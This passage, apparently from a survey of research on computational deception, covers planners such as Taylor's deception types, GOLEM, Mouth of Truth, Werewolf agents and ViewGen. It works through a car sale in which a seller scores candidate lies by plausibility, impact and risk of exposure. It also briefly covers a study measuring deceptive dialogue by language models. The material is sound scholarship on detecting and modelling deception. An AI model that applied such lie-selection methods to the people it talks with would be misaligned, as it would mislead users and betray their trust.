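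Some steps in a deception support the claim itself, while others make the speaker seem more trustworthy. They also appeal to emotions such as peer pressure or the fear of missing something.

A formula from a 1998 workshop on deception and trust helps to show what an e-type has to achieve. Falcone and Sadighi Firozabadi (1999), in *The challenge of trust*, report that Sadighi Firozabadi and Jones set three conditions for agent a to deceive agent b about p by sending a message m:

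- a does not believe p.
- a brings it about that b believes a has sent m.
- a believes that, for b, a's sending m is sufficient evidence that p is true.

Taylor's e-types are ways of making the third condition reasonable. Unlike the CONVINCE operator, this condition concerns a particular hearer and sender. The same message might persuade Mary but not her mother, or work only if it came from someone other than John. If John misjudges what Mary will accept as evidence, the attempt fails.

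### How John gets the television

Taylor's scheme reconstructs John's lie as follows:

1. John wants to watch his programme, so he has to stop Mary watching hers.
2. She must be near the television to watch it. D-type 2 therefore gives him a new goal, which is to make her leave the room.
3. She won't leave without a reason. D-type 6 has him offer her something better. Since she wants entertainment, he looks for entertainment that is more interesting than her programme and takes place somewhere else. Seeing Robert Redford at the theatre meets both requirements.
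4. Mary must now believe that Redford is there. E-type 1 supplies the evidence: John says that he has seen several other girls on their way.

The choice of d-type can also suggest an e-type. In a story from the same children's reader as the fox and the rooster, a sparrow sees a robin holding a worm in his beak. Asking the robin to sing is a demonstration, and the obvious way to persuade him is to compliment his singing. When he opens his beak, he drops the worm and the sparrow takes it. The compliment could even be sincere, since the robin's mistake is about why the sparrow wants a song.

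### Why a longer chain hides more

John could have stopped after his first d-type and told Mary to leave the room, but she would have seen why. Taylor argues that a deceiver should keep adding d-types until the result is believable, because each one moves the final goal further from the original. By the end, John is talking about a film star at a theatre, which Mary is unlikely to connect with the television. She is also more likely to believe him because his goals now seem less opposed to hers, as he appears to be doing her a favour instead of competing for the television.

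Taylor argues from examples and did not test the argument on people. A longer chain can also fail in new ways, since John's version depends on Mary preferring Redford to her programme. But the example shows why a hearer who examines statements one at a time is at a disadvantage. If Mary examines John's remark on its own, she will find that it contradicts nothing she knows and has nothing to do with the television. She might find a film star's visit somewhat surprising, but John could have chosen a duller attraction.

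To see the connection, she would have to work out what she would do if she believed John, and what that would change. She would go to the theatre, leaving the television free for him. This reasoning follows the planner's chain in reverse, back to his goal. It wouldn't prove that he was lying, because he would get the television in the same way if Redford really were there.

A more direct version of the lie also puzzled Taylor. John hides the television guide and tells Mary that her programme has been cancelled, so she goes out to play. Mary could easily check this claim, so John has to remove the evidence first. Taylor asked how John knew to hide the guide, and none of the d-types he had described explained it. A planner that builds only the false story would therefore miss a precaution that many human liars would take.

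### Forty deceptions, few of them usable

Taylor combined eight numbered d-types with five e-types to count 40 possible deceptions for any situation. He said that in most cases only a few would be acceptable. Some combinations hardly make sense, and others would not fool anyone.

The total of forty counts pairs of one d-type and one e-type, so it excludes John's lie, which uses two d-types. If a planner could use any two d-types in order, allowing repeats, along with one e-type, it would have 8 × 8 × 5 = 320 combinations before it discarded the useless ones. Longer chains may hide the deceiver's purpose better, but the planner has many more candidates to consider. Taylor left the problem of choosing the best one for later.

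Taylor had not finished the program. He was writing it to use the first three classes of d-type and all five e-types, with a separate procedure for each type. He hoped to list the combinations for a given situation and see which came closest to the deceptions people produce. He also wanted to study deceptions involving third parties. In one example, a woman loves Bill rather than John, so John writes her a letter saying it is all over and signs it "Bill".

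Much of the later research concentrated on single acts instead. Benke and colleagues (2021) describe recent methods in which an agent tries to make one action or plan as deceptive as possible according to a fixed measure. The deception succeeds if an observer becomes less accurate at recognising the agent's goal. They contrast this with military deception, which usually needs a coherent plan that extends over time and serves some further purpose.

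### Deceit in TALE-SPIN

Taylor planned to connect his program to a simulated world such as TALE-SPIN, which James Meehan had written at Yale in the 1970s. TALE-SPIN generated stories about animals by giving each one goals and working out how it would pursue them. According to *Story Generator Algorithms*, the program kept a separate list of goals for each character and modelled relations between characters, including competition, dominance, affection, trust and deceit.

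One of its failures shows how a character used these relations. Futility Closet's *Modern Literature* (2012) quotes Meehan's account of Henry, a character who ended up negotiating with himself over a piece of cheese. Henry felt honest towards himself, so he decided against a trick. He had no wish to deceive himself and did not feel competitive, but he was dominant over himself, so he refused to hand over the cheese. He then offered himself a worm for it and asked himself where to find one. In this episode, Henry's honesty towards the other party decided whether he would try a trick, without his first working out whether it would succeed.

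TALE-SPIN could also produce a lie without a coherent reason for it. *EP 5.2* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2008) explains the program using a long example from Meehan's dissertation about a hungry bear named Arthur. Arthur asks George Bird a question, and George decides to answer out of kindness. As the blog Grand Text Auto (2008) explains, the program then lost the context of that decision, and George's answer came out as an unkind lie. A hearer who worked out George's kind purpose still could not use it to explain what he said. A small repair could not fix the problem because the planning procedures were too independent of one another. John's lie about Redford is different because every step serves the goal he started with.

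### Obtaining help in GOLEM

Conflict plays a larger part in the decision to deceive in GOLEM, a system for experiments on cooperation between agents with different personalities. An agent's personality affects when it delegates tasks and when it adopts another agent's goal in order to help. In *Deceiving in GOLEM*, Castelfranchi, Falcone and de Rosis (1998) examined how an agent could "strategically pilfer help".

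Suppose one agent helps only those who cannot manage alone. Another agent that could do the job itself then has a reason to pretend to need help, creating a false belief about its abilities. Or it might create a false belief about its intentions by pretending to adopt the first agent's goal in return for help, and drop that goal once it has what it wants. In both cases, the deceiver has to predict how the other agent decides whom to help.

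Falcone and Sadighi Firozabadi summarise the forms of deception that GOLEM allowed. Agents could see different parts of their world, so one could mislead another about physical facts as well as about itself. It could lie, bluff through its behaviour, or leave the other agent ignorant of something important. It could also mislead by accident, because agents did not know all the effects of their actions.

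Agents in GOLEM deceived only as a means to other goals, and only because of conflict. This arose when one agent could not achieve its goal if the other succeeded, or when their social goals clashed. To plan the deception, an agent needed a model of the other's abilities, personality, goals and plans. Few people at the workshop where Castelfranchi and colleagues presented this work were studying such problems. Falcone and Sadighi Firozabadi noted that the sessions on trust drew a large and varied audience, but that researchers mostly still regarded deception as "a sort of game topic".

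## How does a planner with uncertain beliefs choose what to hide and what to assert?

Taylor had no way to pick the best of his forty deceptions, and the default rules for speech acts could not rank lies either. These models recorded what someone believes but not how strongly. A planner that stores degrees of belief can estimate how likely the hearer is to accept a message and how much it would change her beliefs. It can use these estimates to choose one lie over another, or to say nothing.

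### Lying about a neighbouring fact

Mouth of Truth, by De Rosis and colleagues, represents an agent's beliefs as a belief network. Each node is a proposition with a probability, and the links between nodes carry conditional probabilities, such as how likely the ground is to be wet if it has rained. When one node's probability changes, the change spreads along the links to the others.

Dias, Aylett and colleagues (2013), in *The Great Deceivers*, explain how a speaker can exploit the links between a hearer's beliefs. Suppose the speaker wants the hearer to doubt that it rained. It can avoid mentioning the rain and falsely claim that the floor outside is dry. Rain usually wets the floor, so a hearer who accepts the claim will lower her probability for rain. Even if she is wary of being deceived about the weather, she may not think to question a remark about the floor.

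The speaker can plan this only if it can predict how the hearer will reason. In Mouth of Truth, the speaker acts as if the hearer shared its beliefs and rules of reasoning. If the speaker copied its beliefs exactly, it would have nothing to deceive the hearer about, so in a case like Sam's it would have to copy the links but leave out the facts that only Sam knows.

De Rosis and colleagues model how a piece of information affects the hearer's mind. They also discuss the hearer's criteria for believing it, including the plausibility of the content, the informativity of the source and the safety of the information. In the sale of the car, plausibility is how probable Hana finds a claim before Sam makes it. Informativity is how much Sam is in a position to know. She may believe him about a noise he would hear every day, but not about how the previous owner drove. Safety, from Sam's side, depends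 on how easily someone could show that the claim is false. These criteria can conflict, because Hana may find a claim more credible if she could easily check it.

De Rosis and colleagues tried out the model on the imitation game, which suits an indirect strategy. In Turing's original version, the interrogator asks about the length of a player's hair, and the man can reply that his longest strands are about nine inches. His reply mentions only his hair, but it is evidence about whether he is the woman, just as the dry floor is evidence about the rain. An evaluation study supported the method and led De Rosis and colleagues to revise part of it.

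### The car sale in numbers

The following example uses invented figures, and its scoring rules are not those of Mouth of Truth. Let p now stand for "the car is sound". Hana gives p a probability of 0.6. Sam knows that the car is not sound, that its owners often skipped the yearly service, that it has been in an accident and that the gearbox makes a noise. The table shows how probable Hana thinks each statement would be if the car were sound and if it were not.

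| What Sam says | Probability if sound | Probability if not | Plausibility | Her belief in p if she accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A garage serviced it every year." | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| "It has never been in an accident." | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| "The gearbox makes no noise." | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| "The gearbox makes a noise." | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Nothing | | | | 0.60 |

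For the claim about servicing, the calculation is:

1. The car is sound and a garage serviced it yearly: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.
2. The car is not sound but a garage serviced it yearly: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.
3. The plausibility of the claim is the sum, 0.64.
4. If she accepts the claim, her belief that the car is sound becomes 0.48 / 0.64 = 0.75.

The claim about accidents would persuade her more, but she is less likely to believe it. This trade-off is partly unavoidable, because a statement she already takes for granted won't change her mind. A claim's plausibility multiplied by the belief it produces gives the number in step 1, which can never exceed her starting belief of 0.6. A claim that would raise her belief to 0.90 can therefore have a plausibility of at most 0.6 / 0.90, or about 0.67.

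He has to weigh the criteria against one another to choose. Suppose he scores both claims from 0 to 1 on each criterion. His impact score is the fraction of the remaining gap to certainty that a claim would close, which is 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375 for the servicing claim and 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 for the accident claim. His safety score is his guess at the chance that a claim won't be refuted. He gives the servicing claim 0.9 because the garage has closed, and the accident claim only 0.5 because Hana can check an accident register.

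| Weight on impact | Weight on plausibility | Weight on safety | Servicing | Accidents | Sam's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.58 | accidents |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.56 | servicing |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.63 | accidents |

Even a small weight on safety changes the choice, and extra weight on impact changes it back. The weights should depend on what Sam needs. If Hana will buy at a belief of 0.7, the claim about servicing is enough, and the other claim's extra impact is wasted. If she will buy only at 0.8, the claim about servicing is not enough on its own.

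Sam could also combine two modest lies. Suppose that, given the car's condition, its servicing history and gearbox noise are independent. If Sam says that a garage serviced the car every year and that the gearbox is quiet, the two claims together have a plausibility of 0.51 and would raise Hana's belief to 0.84. They are more plausible than the single claim about accidents and still raise her belief above 0.8, but Sam would then have two false statements to defend.

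Sam could instead treat plausibility as the chance that Hana accepts a claim, and assume that her belief otherwise stays at 0.6. Her expected belief is then 0.696 after the claim about servicing and 0.72 after the claim about accidents, so Sam would narrowly prefer the second. But if she looks the car up in the register and finds the accident, her belief falls to 0.40, even before she allows for Sam having lied. If denying the accident has more than a 7.5% chance of prompting her to look, Sam does better to talk about the servicing. Above 37.5%, even saying nothing is better than denying the accident.

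### When silence is better than a lie

Hana's belief would stay at 0.6 if Sam said nothing, fall to 0.23 if he admitted the noise, and rise to 0.73 if he denied it. She would also find the denial more plausible than any of his other claims. If Sam considers only impact and plausibility, he should therefore lie about the noise.

Silence is safer for Sam because a short test drive would expose a denial. Once Hana hears the gearbox, her belief in the car falls to 0.23 whether Sam denied the noise or just didn't mention it. But if he denied it, she also has evidence that he lies, and she may reconsider everything else he told her. A planner that gives safety no weight would ignore this risk and nearly always prefer a favourable lie to concealment.

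Silence protects the seller only if Hana draws no conclusion from it. If she asks directly whether the gearbox is noisy, she will expect a seller with a quiet gearbox to say so, and an evasive answer may hurt him nearly as much as an admission.

If she has already heard the noise, Sam can still blame a loose exhaust. Suppose a loose exhaust would make the same noise in any car, and is equally likely in sound and unsound cars. The noise is then no evidence about the gearbox, so her belief returns from 0.23 to 0.6. This is the masking that Poggi and colleagues described. In a belief network, it works by giving the hearer another cause for something she has observed.

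Takahashi and Yokohama, in *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*, study concealment without probabilities. In their dialogues, one agent tries to persuade another and may hide something it knows. It chooses its arguments using a model of what the opponent will accept. Takahashi and Yokohama define both dishonest arguments and suspicious ones in terms of which arguments the agents accept, so their theory covers the hearer's suspicion as well as the speaker's plan.

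### What if the hearer's network is different?

Sam assumes that the probabilities in the table are Hana's. If he has copied them from his own network, he may be wrong. Perhaps she thinks that owners have a car serviced every year mainly when it gives trouble, and puts the probability of yearly servicing at 0.5 for a sound car and 0.8 for an unsound one. His lie would then lower her belief that the car is sound from 0.6 to 0.48, making her less likely to buy even though she believed him.

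Carofiglio and de Rosis (2001), in *Exploiting Uncertainty and Incomplete Knowledge in Deceptive Argumentation*, had already approached deception as a matter of using what a hearer is unsure of or does not know. Another of their papers from the same year concerned how to weight the beliefs that one agent ascribes to another in deceptive exchanges. The car sale shows why such weights matter. Sam may not know whether Hana has heard the gearbox. This affects his choice between two lies:

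- If he says that a garage serviced the car every year, her belief will be 0.75 if she hasn't heard the noise, but only 0.375 if she has.
- If he says that a loose exhaust is making the noise, her belief will be 0.6 in either case. If she hasn't heard it, he has drawn her attention to it for no benefit.

If she accepts whatever he says, talking about the servicing and talking about the exhaust have equal expected results when he thinks there is a 40% chance that she has heard the noise. Below 40%, he should talk about the servicing, and above it, about the exhaust. His best lie therefore depends on his uncertainty about what she has heard, even though he knows everything relevant about the car.

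Researchers on honest persuasion faced the same problem and used separate networks. *A Bayesian Approach to Automating Argumentation*, by McConachy, Korb and Zukerman, describes NAG, a program that builds arguments for a given conclusion. One network, the normative model, measures how well an argument supports the conclusion, and the other, the user model, estimates how persuasive the user will find it. McConachy and colleagues adjusted the user model's calculations to imitate some common weaknesses of human reasoning, so the program does not rely on people updating their beliefs correctly.

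NAG searches for arguments that are both persuasive and correct, which McConachy and colleagues call "nice". It works towards a target range of belief in each network, so it can try to produce mild doubt as well as firm conviction. Without the requirement on the normative network, NAG would choose whatever argument persuaded the user, whether or not it was correct, and the user model would need no change.

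### One level or two in a game of Werewolf

In Mouth of Truth, the speaker considers what the hearer will believe about the world. A speaker may also need to consider what the hearer believes about the speaker. Dias and colleagues compared agents with one and two levels of nested belief in Werewolf, a party game in which one player has to lie. They do not count the agent's own beliefs as a level, so their two-level agent has the three levels that Cohen and Perrault required of a liar.

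Their version has five players, a werewolf and four victims who do not know who the werewolf is. In each round, every player accuses someone. The player the group settles on leaves the game and reveals their role. The victims win if they find the werewolf before the last turn, and the werewolf wins if it survives until only one victim is left. Dias and colleagues developed the agents for MIXER, a game that teaches children aged 9 to 11 that people who play by different rules are not necessarily cheating.

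An agent in this system keeps a separate model of each other player, and a two-level agent also models each player's models of the others. With three players, each agent needs six models for two levels, fourteen for three and thirty for four. An agent also has to work out who saw what. If A knows that B and C both noticed something but that B cannot see C, A updates its model of B but not its model of B's model of C. The agent applies its own inference rules in every model, so here too the deceiver assumes that others think as it does.

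The victims apply five rules to the accusations:

- I suspect anyone whom an unsuspected player has accused.
- I stop suspecting a player who accuses someone I suspect.
- I suspect players who accused a victim whom the group eliminated in the previous round.
- A player who accuses someone suspects them.
- An accused player suspects the accuser.

The one-level werewolf tries to eliminate the victims who suspect it. It also tries to make one victim, V, suspect another, V₂, whom nobody has accused yet, so its goal has the form B(V, V₂ is the werewolf). The two-level werewolf tries not to draw attention. It wants V to believe that it shares V's suspicions, so its goal is B(V, B(W, V₂ is the werewolf)), where W is the werewolf. The werewolf therefore accuses players whom others are already accusing. By the second rule, this can also clear it of suspicion.

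Dias and colleagues ran each version of the werewolf ten times against victims with one level of nested belief. The one-level werewolf never won and never lasted four rounds. The two-level werewolf won twice and survived 0.6 turns longer on average. This is weak evidence that the second level helps, because if the two versions were equally good and won two of the twenty games between them, both wins would go to the two-level werewolf about 24% of the time.

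They then showed sixty people, mostly aged 19 to 25, a video of one version and asked them to work out who was lying. Viewers of the two-level version rated the werewolf much higher for intelligence, responsiveness to the other players and skill at deceiving them. But each video showed the version's longest game, so viewers of the two-level version presumably saw the werewolf win, while the other group saw it lose. The result alone could have affected their opinion of its skill.

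The two versions also had different strategies. *Lie to Me* (Dias, Reis and Paiva, 2013) explains that both could simulate the victims' rules to work out whom they suspected. Whether V suspects the werewolf is a first-level belief, so a one-level planner could seemingly use the second rule to find the same accusation without asking what V thinks the werewolf believes. The experiment shows that lying low was somewhat better than spreading new suspicions, but it does not establish that the extra level was necessary.

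Both werewolves also had an advantage over their opponents because the victims could not consider what a player would gain from an accusation. To save computation, the agents modelled other players' inferences but not their planning. Dias and colleagues left reasoning about others' goals and plans for future work.

### Trust and doubt about the hearer's mind

Sarkadi and colleagues added a calculation of whether a deception is worth attempting. They drew on Interpersonal Deception Theory, which holds that success in human deception depends on trust, communicative skill and cognitive load, the amount of information a person has to handle at once. Their model includes trust and skill but leaves out cognitive load, even though the theory predicts that an overloaded deceiver is more likely to give himself away. They planned to add it later.

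In their model, the speaker estimates the chance of success by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1:

chance of success = hearer's trust × speaker's skill × speaker's confidence in his model of the hearer

Skill here means the speaker's ability to judge how much the hearer trusts him. A cautious speaker attempts a deception only if the result is at least 0.75, and a reckless one only if it is at least 0.25. If the three numbers behind that result are equal, each must be at least 0.91 for a cautious speaker but only 0.63 for a reckless one. The hearer accepts a statement if her trust reaches a threshold, which is 0.25 if she is credulous and 0.75 if she is sceptical. Below that threshold, she believes the opposite of what she hears.

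The speaker plans by adding each possible answer to his record of the hearer's beliefs and checking whether the conclusion he wants would follow. In an example from Sarkadi and colleagues, Hana asks Sam whether the car he is selling is safe. Sam believes it is not, but he wants her to buy it and thinks she buys cars she considers safe. If he is reckless and all three numbers are 0.8, his estimate is 0.51, so he tells her it is safe. She is sceptical, but her trust of 0.8 is just high enough, and she decides to buy.

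The result is stranger if Sam is cautious and Hana is sceptical, with a trust of only 0.4, while his skill and confidence are still 0.8.

1. Sam finds that "The car is safe" would lead Hana to buy it.
2. He estimates his chance of success as 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26.
3. This is below 0.75, so he gives up on the deception and truthfully answers that the car is not safe.
4. Hana's trust is also below 0.75, so she concludes that the car is safe.
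5. She decides to buy it.

Sarkadi and colleagues call this unintended deception, and consider it their most significant result because it shows how scepticism can harm the sceptic. Sam did not expect his answer to mislead Hana, so this is not deception as Castelfranchi and Poggi defined it, even though she reaches exactly the belief he wanted. A speaker who foresaw her reaction could deceive her by telling the truth, but Sarkadi and colleagues note that planning this would take more levels of nested belief than their agents have.

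The result depends heavily on the rule that a hearer believes the opposite of a statement she distrusts. Suppose instead that Hana has no opinion about the car and treats her trust as the probability that Sam is telling the truth. With a trust of 0.4, his answer would leave her 60% sure that the car is safe, which may not be enough for her to buy it. With a trust of 0.7, she would be 70% sure that it is unsafe, but the sceptical rule would still make her believe that it is safe. Hana could avoid this mistake by suspending judgement, as a suspicious hearer does in Appelt and Konolige's theory.

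Sarkadi and colleagues represent the speaker's doubts about the hearer's mind, which Mouth of Truth's copied network leaves out, but they reduce those doubts to one number. Sam cannot work out from a confidence of 0.8 which of his beliefs about Hana might be wrong, so he cannot compare the lie about the servicing with the one about the exhaust. Their hearer also judges only the source of a claim, so if she trusts Sam enough, she will accept an extraordinary claim as readily as an ordinary one. When two lies would lead her to the same conclusion, the planner therefore has no reason to prefer the more plausible one.

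Unlike Cohen and Perrault's program, theirs records where each belief came from. It runs on Jason, a platform for programming agents, which adds this label automatically. If Sam, the seller, tells Hana that the car is safe, she stores the claim with a note that it came from him.

### Language models without an explicit plan

In these planners, a programmer can read the speaker's beliefs, the speaker's model of the hearer and the reason for choosing a message, but language models provide no such record. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) measures deception in conversations that include the sale of a house. A second language model judges whether a reply gives the buyer false information and rates how deceptive it is. In one example, it rates a reply 5, or "entirely false", because the house is small and has no garage.

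The judge can check the reply against the facts about the house. But a false answer about the garage could be a careless error, so it does not prove that the seller's model represented the buyer's beliefs, compared several messages and chose this one for its effect.

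## How can a hearer tell a lie from an honest mistake or an implied meaning?

A false statement can come from a liar, from someone who is mistaken, or from someone who is joking and expects the hearer to realise it. These cases call for different responses. Isaac and Bridewell (2014), in *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*, suggest that a hearer might confront a liar but gently correct a sincere but mistaken speaker. In the 1990s, researchers tried to build such distinctions into ViewGen, a dialogue program that Afzal Ballim and Yorick Wilks had developed. ViewGen assumes that a speaker shares its own beliefs except where it has evidence that the speaker disagrees.

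### Building someone else's point of view

ViewGen stores its beliefs in groups called environments. A topic environment contains propositions about one subject, such as atoms or a man called John. A viewpoint contains one agent's beliefs about various topics. Viewpoints can be nested, so ViewGen's beliefs about John can include John's view of the earth. A proposition p in that inner viewpoint means that ViewGen believes that John believes p, written B(V, B(John, p)).

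The program builds most nested viewpoints only when it needs them. *Belief Ascription, Metaphor, and Intensional Identification* (Ballim, Wilks and Barnden, 1991) defends this by asking readers whether they already know what Gorbachev believes the US President believes about Qaddafi. Most people could work out an answer, but few would have one stored. The idea goes back to *Beliefs, Points of View, and Multiple Environments* (Wilks and Bien, 1983), which proposed computing A's beliefs about B from what the system already stores about A and B separately.

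ViewGen has two rules for filling a viewpoint, which Lee and Wilks, in *An ascription-based approach to Speech Acts*, state as follows:

- Default ascription: if ViewGen believes something, it can ascribe that belief to any other agent, unless there is contrary evidence. It believes that the world is round, so it assumes that John does too.
- Stereotypical ascription: if ViewGen associates an attitude with a class of people, it can ascribe that attitude to any member of the class, again unless there is contrary evidence. Once it believes that John is a doctor, it assumes he knows that antibiotics treat bacteria.

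The contrary evidence is usually a stored belief that the agent thinks the opposite. Suppose ViewGen stores the beliefs that John is six feet tall, that he is unhealthy, and that he thinks he is healthy. When it builds John's view of himself, it copies his height across but not the belief that he is unhealthy, because John thinks the opposite. The program also has to recognise conflicts that don't involve the word "not", so "healthy" should block "sick", and blue eyes should block green ones.

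Default ascription doesn't apply to goals, because people want different things and drop a goal once they have achieved it. It also doesn't apply to what Ballim and colleagues call atypical beliefs, which include expertise, self-knowledge and secrets. A woman may know how many fillings she has, but she wouldn't assume that anyone else knows, except perhaps her dentist.

Many lies concern atypical beliefs. Sam knows the state of his gearbox from driving the car and would like to keep it secret. Even if Hana has found out about it, she can't assume by default that he knows too.

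### What an utterance adds

Mark Lee and Wilks extended ViewGen to represent goals, intentions and 20 types of speech act. Their inform act has two preconditions: the speaker believes p and has the goal that the hearer believe p. They did not give it a fixed list of effects. When ViewGen hears someone inform it of p, it tries to ascribe both preconditions to the speaker, and contrary evidence can block either one. This resembles Perrault's default rules, but accepting p is a separate step, as it was for Cohen and Perrault. Lee and Wilks set three conditions for it:

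1. ViewGen believes that the speaker believes p.
2. ViewGen does not believe not p.
3. ViewGen believes that the speaker is trustworthy.

Before accepting anything, the program can compare what a speaker seems to believe with what it knew about the speaker beforehand.

### "Mark isn't here"

In 1997 the two researchers used this comparison to separate lies from mistakes. In one of their examples, David tells ViewGen, "Mark isn't here." Let p stand for his statement. ViewGen tries to make two ascriptions:

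- B(V, B(David, p)): David believes that Mark isn't here.
- B(V, G(David, B(V, p))): David wants ViewGen to believe it.

What happens next depends on what ViewGen believed before he spoke.

| ViewGen's prior beliefs | David believes p | David wants ViewGen to believe p | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B(V, not p) and B(V, B(David, not p)) | blocked | ascribed | deception |
| B(V, not p) and B(V, B(David, p)) | consistent with prior belief | ascribed | mistaken belief |
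| B(V, not p) only | no evidence either way | ascribed | could be either |

In the first row, ViewGen believes that Mark is here and that David knows it, so it can't ascribe a belief in p to David. It can still ascribe to him the goal of making ViewGen believe p. A special rule then adds the goal G(David, B(V, B(David, p))), because a liar also wants to seem sincere. In the second row, ViewGen already believes that David is mistaken, so his statement fits the beliefs it expected him to have. It ascribes both preconditions to him but does not accept p, because it believes the opposite.

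The third row is the most common of the three. ViewGen has information showing that the statement is false, but no separate information about what David believes. He may have seen Mark a minute ago, or he may not have looked in the right room. The two researchers concluded that the program could not determine from this whether he was lying or mistaken.

In this case, the rules could lead an implementation to treat David's remark as either a mistake or a lie. In *Belief ascription in mixed initiative dialogue*, Lee lets the program ascribe the false statement to the speaker as a mistaken belief unless contrary evidence blocks it, so by default David is treated as mistaken. But if ViewGen had worked out David's view of the office before he spoke, and had treated Mark's presence as common knowledge, default ascription would have produced B(V, B(David, not p)), and his remark would look like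 a lie. To avoid classifying the remark as a lie because of a guess, the program has to distinguish beliefs it has evidence for from beliefs it has ascribed by default.

A hearer can use stereotypes to infer some of what a speaker knows. Suppose a mechanic has told Hana that the gearbox in Sam's car slips, and she assumes that people who have driven a car for years know its faults. She can then infer that Sam knows about the gearbox, so his assurance that it is sound fits the pattern for deception. But if Sam bought the car yesterday and Hana doesn't know that, the same stereotype could lead her to accuse him of lying when he is honestly mistaken.

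The rules also don't cover a speaker who has no opinion. If Hana knows that Sam has never driven the car, she has reason to think that he doesn't believe his own assurance. But he doesn't believe the opposite either, so no contrary belief stops her from ascribing the belief to him. Isaac and Bridewell, who adopted default ascription from ViewGen, later added an operator for ignorance. In their framework, recording that someone is ignorant of p stops the program from ascribing a belief in p to them, just as recording that they believe not p would.

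### Correcting a patient

Lee was working on medical counselling, where the difference between a lie and a mistake affects what the program should do next. In Lee's sample dialogue, a patient with abdominal pain says the pain resembles an earlier bout of appendix trouble and adds, "But I was told that this is never serious." This belief is dangerous, so ViewGen interrupts its questions about symptoms to correct it, then returns to the diagnosis.

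A correction in ViewGen is an inform act with the extra precondition that the speaker thinks the hearer believes the opposite. This precondition holds if the patient is mistaken, but not if the patient knows that the condition can be serious and is only pretending otherwise, because there is then no false belief to correct. The program would then need a different response, such as finding out why the patient wants to play down the symptoms.

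Some errors need no correction, such as the patient's use of "stomach" to mean the whole abdomen. ViewGen can store this loose usage in its stereotype of patients and interpret the word accordingly. Without that stereotype, it might mistake ordinary speech for a false report of where the pain is.

### "David will be happy"

Another of their examples involves a remark that is probably false but not meant to deceive. ViewGen tells a user called Simon that it has just deleted a subdirectory. Simon replies, "David will be happy." Let h stand for Simon's statement, d for "ViewGen has deleted the subdirectory" and r for "deleting it will make David unhappy". ViewGen believes that Simon believes r. It interprets his reply as follows:

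1. ViewGen has told Simon about the deletion, so it can assume that he now believes d and knows that ViewGen believes it.
2. Simon informs ViewGen of h. The first ascription to try is B(V, B(Simon, h)).
3. Simon's viewpoint contains r and d, which together imply that David will not be happy. This blocks the ascription and gives B(V, B(Simon, not h)) instead. Simon is therefore not mistaken.
4. He could still be lying, so ViewGen considers what he thinks it knows. It simulates Simon ascribing his own belief about David to it by default: B(V, B(Simon, B(V, r))).
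5. Simon also knows that ViewGen believes d. He should therefore expect it to conclude that David will be unhappy: B(V, B(Simon, B(V, not h))).
6. By one more default ascription, he should expect ViewGen to assume that he has reached the same conclusion: B(V, B(Simon, B(V, B(Simon, not h)))).
7. A liar has to think that the hearer won't see through the lie. Simon expects ViewGen to know that he doesn't believe h, so he isn't trying to deceive it.

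That leaves an implied meaning. To find it, ViewGen looks for a plan that connects the remark with a goal Simon might plausibly have. Simon expects ViewGen to realise that the deletion will upset David, and he could plausibly want it to realise this, so ViewGen ascribes the goal G(Simon, B(V, not h)) to him. This blocks G(Simon, B(V, h)), the goal ViewGen would normally ascribe after an inform act, because Simon can't want ViewGen to believe both. ViewGen concludes that he was being ironic and meant the opposite of what he said.

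The belief in step 6 is unusually complex. Lee and Wilks report that in an earlier study of recorded dialogues, Lee found no exchange that needed more than two levels of nested belief. This is one reason ViewGen builds deeper levels only on demand. Simon can simulate ViewGen's reasoning himself, so he can expect it to reason this way, and he chose his words so that it would.

### When people mistake a joke for a lie

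Psychologists draw the same distinctions for human hearers. Sullivan, Winner and Tager-Flusberg (2003) explain in *Can Adolescents With Williams Syndrome Tell the Difference Between Lies and Jokes?* that a hearer can tell a mistake from a lie only by knowing what the speaker believes. To tell a lie from an ironic joke, the hearer must also know what the speaker thinks the hearer knows.

Their experiment varied only this second kind of knowledge. In one story, a boy, Frank, hasn't cleaned up his dishes, and his grandfather has seen them. Frank then makes a false claim about the chore. In the lie version, he doesn't know his grandfather has seen the dishes, and in the joke version he does. The experimenters read Frank's words in a neutral tone so that their delivery wouldn't reveal whether he was lying or joking.

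The participants were 39 children and adolescents with Williams syndrome, Prader–Willi syndrome or an intellectual disability of unknown cause. Each heard two stories that ended in a lie and two that ended in a joke. Thirty-five identified both lies, but only four identified both jokes. The others usually called the jokes lies because what the child in the story said wasn't true. Yet 22 participants correctly answered at least three of the four questions about whether the child knew that the adult knew the truth. Many participants therefore understood the nested belief but did not use it to interpret the remark. ViewGen avoided this problem by making the nested belief an explicit condition of its test.

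Their test can also fail in the opposite direction, by taking a lie for a joke. In the first row of the table, ViewGen has the correct beliefs that Mark is here and that David knows it. If it applies steps 4 to 6, it can assume by default that David expects it to know where Mark is, and even to know that he knows. David's lie then meets the condition for irony. ViewGen can still classify the statement as a lie only if something blocks these ascriptions. It might have evidence that David thinks it can't see into the office, or it might treat Mark's whereabouts as a secret. To recognise a lie reliably, the program therefore needs to establish that the statement is false, that the speaker knows this, and that the speaker thinks the hearer doesn't.

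### Answers that take the long way round

ViewGen can also find hidden goals by checking whether a speaker could have reached the apparent goal more directly. It works out a plan that explains the utterance, then searches for one with fewer steps. If it finds one, it assumes that the speaker had a reason for choosing the longer plan.

Suppose ViewGen asks a computer expert whether it can switch off the machine, and the expert replies, "You will damage the hard drive." A simple "no" would have answered the question, so ViewGen concludes that the expert also wanted to teach it about hard drives, a typical goal for experts talking to novices.

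The speaker may instead be avoiding something that a direct answer would bring up. Someone asked whether they have checked the cakes in the oven might reply that they were watching a pan of water boil. Lee gives the example of a patient who changes the subject to avoid a difficult question. Lee assumed that such a speaker intends the hearer to notice the evasion, but the same comparison could expose a speaker who hopes the hearer won't notice.

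If Hana asks Sam whether the gearbox slips and he tells her that a garage serviced it in March, the test should detect that his answer is indirect. It would not flag a flat "no", because that is the shortest answer he could give, whether it is true or false. The test is therefore better suited to detecting evasive half-truths than outright lies.

### What the tests need to know in advance

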